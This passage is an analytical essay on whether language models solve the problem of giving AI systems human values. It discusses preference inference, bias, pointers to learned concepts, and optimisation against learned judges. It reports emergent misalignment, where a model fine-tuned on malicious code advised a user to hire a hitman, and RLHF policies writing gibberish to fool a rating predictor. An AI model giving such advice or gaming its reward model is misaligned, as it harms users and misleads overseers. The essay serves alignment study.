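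Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the older argument. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the story is about the complexity of what designers must get a superintelligence to want. He had never meant that such a system could not predict or understand human values. A con artist can know exactly what his victim cares about without caring about it himself, and a system could likewise describe human values perfectly while pursuing something else.

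Another reply under Barnett's post compared his short message with a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. That program is also short, but nobody thinks it would make a powerful system safe. A defender of Barnett answered that a stranger on the phone would lack context and be too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model built into the system could use the same information as the system and work at the same speed. This is an advantage, though the larger system would still have to act on the model's answers.

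Barnett has good evidence that MIRI's researchers thought both problems were hard, not just getting a system to care. He quotes Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares called it fairly realistic that Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, told to fill a cauldron, would flood the room. But MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, warned that even if a system was clever enough to work out the intended goal, its designers would still have to make it pursue that goal. Barnett's evidence therefore doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's distinction.

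Barnett shows that designers no longer have to write out a judgement of ordinary outcomes, because they can get a usable one from a model trained on a corpus. Yudkowsky shows that a system can contain this judgement without having it as its aim. He doesn't show that the difficulty of giving a system that aim still depends on how complex human values are. If training can make a system act on a concept it has already learned, designers only have to give the system a reference to that concept.

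It is also hard to tell from outside what a system aims at. One commenter under Barnett's post asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and had none of its own. A year later, Barnett put more weight on conduct. He wrote that language models usually do what the user intended, whereas the machines in thought experiments from around 2015 followed instructions to literal extremes. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, agreed that current models do care about people's preferences, but questioned whether powerful systems would do so robustly, for instance when they optimise much harder.

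### Why a description does not choose

A corpus contains both kindness and cruelty, and the training objective doesn't rank a warning about fraud above a fraudster's letter. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, makes a similar point about facts and stereotypes, using three statements about nurses:

- Nurses work in healthcare.
- Nurses often dress in blue when they are on duty.
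- At a formal event, a nurse will probably be in a dress.

All three statements are true as generalisations about the United States. The one about healthcare follows from the meaning of the word "nurse", while the two about clothes depend on what people happen to wear. Guessing that someone is a nurse from the colour of her work clothes does no harm, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Resnik argues that a language model has no basis for distinguishing the three statements, because it is trained only to assign high probability to observed text.

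Suppose that the word after "The nurse said that" is "she" in 90% of cases and "he" in the other 10%. A model that predicts these probabilities has an average loss of 0.47 bits, while one that gives both words equal probability has a loss of 1 bit. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the imbalance, whether it comes from the meaning of a word or from an unfair society.

Resnik's conclusion is probably too strong in one respect. A corpus also contains many sentences telling people not to assume that a nurse is a woman, and a model can learn to predict those. He grants that models can describe the distinction when asked, and he doesn't claim to have proved that they fail to represent it. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models could describe African Americans in positive terms while still showing prejudice against speakers of their dialect, and Resnik cites this as evidence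 that models may not apply a standard they can describe.

### Behaviour does not determine preferences

Perhaps a learner could avoid this problem by inferring what people want from what they do and adopting that as its aim. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It is difficult because people often act against their own preferences, so the learner has to infer both what someone wants and how well they pursue it.

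*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. An explanation fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

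Suppose that a man always smokes alone after dinner and never smokes near his baby granddaughter. At least four explanations fit.

| How he chooses (p) | What he values (R) |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for what he does, 0 for the alternative |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for what he does, 0 for the alternative |
| Follows this pattern whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |
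| Protects the child, but gives in to cravings when alone | His own health and the child's |

Most people would find the last explanation most sensible. A helper who accepted it would help him stop smoking, while one who accepted the explanation in the top row would buy him cigarettes. The explanation with negative rewards implies that he would be better off smoking over the baby. Observing the man further cannot distinguish the four explanations, because they all predict the same behavior in every situation.

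The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann show why it fails here. A short program can turn a record of the man's behaviour into any of the top three explanations. For example, it can go through the record and give a reward of 1 to each action that he takes. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity,

K(top three) ≤ K(π) + c₁

Any explanation that fits also produces the behaviour when someone applies its planner to its reward function, which gives

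K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₂

Together, these inequalities mean no explanation that fits can be simpler than the top three by more than the small constant c₁ + c₂. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible explanation to be longer, because it also has to record which parts of his behaviour reflect his wishes and which reflect weakness.

Even a learner that somehow favoured the sensible explanation would also have to rule out a version in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it back. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the second is only a few symbols longer, so simplicity can hardly distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

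The argument depends on the language used to measure simplicity. Someone could invent a programming language that represents the sensible explanation as a single digit, but the answer would then be built into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language without defining one, and they call this part of their argument semi-formal.

They also consider how badly a learner with no assumptions about the planner could do. Let the regret of a policy be the best achievable total reward minus the total that the policy earns. A result they take from Everitt and colleagues (2017) then gives, for every policy π,

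max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

A larger corpus doesn't remove the problem, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows the man's behaviour completely. Writing is behaviour too. If he posts "I wish I could stop smoking", the learner can treat the post as a report of what he wants only if it assumes that people usually mean what they write. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and compare the need for them to David Hume's point that one cannot derive "ought" from "is".

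People often agree when they judge someone to be irrational, which suggests that they share many of the assumptions behind those judgements. A corpus contains plenty of such judgements, and a language model can learn to predict them. Designers would still have to decide that these judgements, rather than some other pattern in the text, should guide the system, though that decision might be short to state.

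### A pointer of thirty bits

Suppose that a model has learned to imitate a billion characters from its corpus, some admirable and others dreadful, and that someone has numbered them. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, 30 bits, or less than four bytes, are enough to choose one. A full description of the character might take megabytes, but the number doesn't have to include it because the model already holds that information.

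This is the strongest numerical case for Barnett's side, but 30 bits would only identify an entry by its number in an agreed list, and no such list exists. Designers have to indicate what they want through words, examples or rewards, and the result depends on the concepts the model has formed. They may ask for an honest adviser when the model's nearest concept is an adviser whom everyone considers honest. The two concepts agree about nearly all the advisers in the corpus and differ only in the most important cases, liars whom nobody has caught.

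Some of the concepts that designers need may also be rare in the training text. One reply under Barnett's post argued that a superintelligence should have aims such as corrigibility (readiness to accept correction) and low impact on the world. These are not ordinary human values, so people seldom display them in the text. Another commenter answered that people have written about both ideas and that corrigibility is largely an elaboration of doing what certain people say. A model could probably explain corrigibility from such writing, but it has seen far fewer examples of people practising it than of people being kind or ambitious.

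The pointer must also work in situations that the corpus doesn't cover. For example, a kind doctor in a nineteenth-century novel has no recorded opinion on copying a human mind into a computer. If the novel leaves 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions open, settling them takes 1,000 more bits, or 125 bytes. The extra length is trivial, but nobody knows in advance what the questions are. The learner's inductive bias determines the answer to any question the designers don't settle.

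A better model does not necessarily make it easier to choose the right aim, either. As the model learns more concepts, pointers to good aims become shorter, but so do pointers to bad ones. Another commenter in the same discussion therefore argued that the relevant measure is an aim's complexity for a system that already has a detailed model of the world. If training produces the simplest aim that fits, the intended aim has to be simpler than its rivals. In the numbered list, the saint and the swindler each take 30 bits to specify, and one wrong digit can replace one with the other. AlphaZero would learn to lose if someone reversed the sign of the result it trains on, which is a change of a single bit.

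### Malicious code and harmful advice

An experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) suggests that a small amount of training can change a model's behavior on subjects far removed from that training. According to Resnik, they fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to write malicious Python code, then gave them prompts unrelated to software. When one user wrote that she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do, the model suggested hiring a hitman to kill him. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

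Fine-tuning typically uses far less text than pretraining. A set of ten million tokens, for example, would be about 1/600,000 the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Training on malicious code could hardly have taught a model what a hitman is or why someone might hire one. The model must have learned that from its pretraining corpus, and the fine-tuning made it more likely to use that knowledge.

Resnik's explanation is that the fine-tuning gave the model an implicit instruction to be harmful, which spread through its web of associations. In terms of the numbered list, the examples of malicious code may have pointed to a malicious character, who also gives malicious advice. The hitman answer fits this explanation but can't confirm it alone, since damage to the model's earlier safety training might produce something similar. A single reply also isn't enough to tell how often the models behaved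 this way.

If the explanation is right, it supports both sides of the argument about pointers. Broad conduct can depend on a small amount of additional information, as Barnett's argument requires, which is convenient for designers who know what effect that information will have. Tice and colleagues lowered misalignment in their experiments by training on text about well-behaved AI systems, which suggests that a small addition can also improve conduct. But a short pointer is dangerous if designers can set one by accident. The fine-tuning examples were code that didn't mention husbands or murder, so developers who looked only at them would have had little reason to expect such advice.

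### Searching hard against a learned judgement

If designers do get a model to judge outcomes much as a thoughtful person would, they could use it to direct a search for the best plan. This use requires far more of the model than predicting text does. A language model's loss is an average over ordinary text, so rare errors barely affect it. An extra 20 bits of loss on one token in a million raises the average by only 0.00002 bits per token. But a search selects for the highest-scoring plans, including plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them.

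Suppose a judge misjudges one plan in a million. Each of these plans would be disastrous, but the judge scores it higher than any good plan. A program draws plans at random and carries out the highest-scoring one.

| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a disastrous one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. Each doubling of the number of plans takes one more bit of selection and at most doubles the chance of choosing a disastrous plan. Thirty doublings take the search from one plan to about a billion, enough to make even a one-in-a-billion error likely. Real errors may not have the highest scores, in which case a search may do much better than the table suggests. But a search that deliberately improves its plans can find errors much faster than random drawing.

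Designers can reduce the error rate by looking for such plans themselves and correcting the judge. If they reduced it to one in a billion, the search through 10 million plans would choose a disastrous one about 1% of the time. A search through 10 billion would again be almost certain to fail. How accurate the judge must be therefore depends on how many plans the designers intend to search, and no fixed score on a test of moral questions can guarantee that it is accurate enough.

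A similar problem already occurs in post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict the ratings, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Developers usually maximise something like

average predicted rating − β · D(new model ‖ old model)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. Resnik cites an observation by Lambert and colleagues (2022) that without the second term, training can lead the model to write gibberish that fools the rating predictor into giving a high score. No human rater would prefer the gibberish. The predictor learned from ordinary outputs and is unreliable on text unlike any of them.

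The penalty keeps the model close to text it might have written anyway. Resnik objects that it also preserves the harmful associations developers wanted to remove, because they are part of the same learned structure as everything useful. Lowering β gives the ratings more influence over those associations but also gives the model more room to exploit mistakes in the predicted ratings.

Developers may find a satisfactory compromise for a chatbot that answers familiar questions. This is harder for a system that has to find plans nobody has thought of, because its best plans may be very different from anything in the corpus. In chess, the rules determine who has won even in positions nobody has seen. A judgement learned from text has no such rule to check it against, and it is least reliable for the unfamiliar plans that a powerful search is most likely to find.
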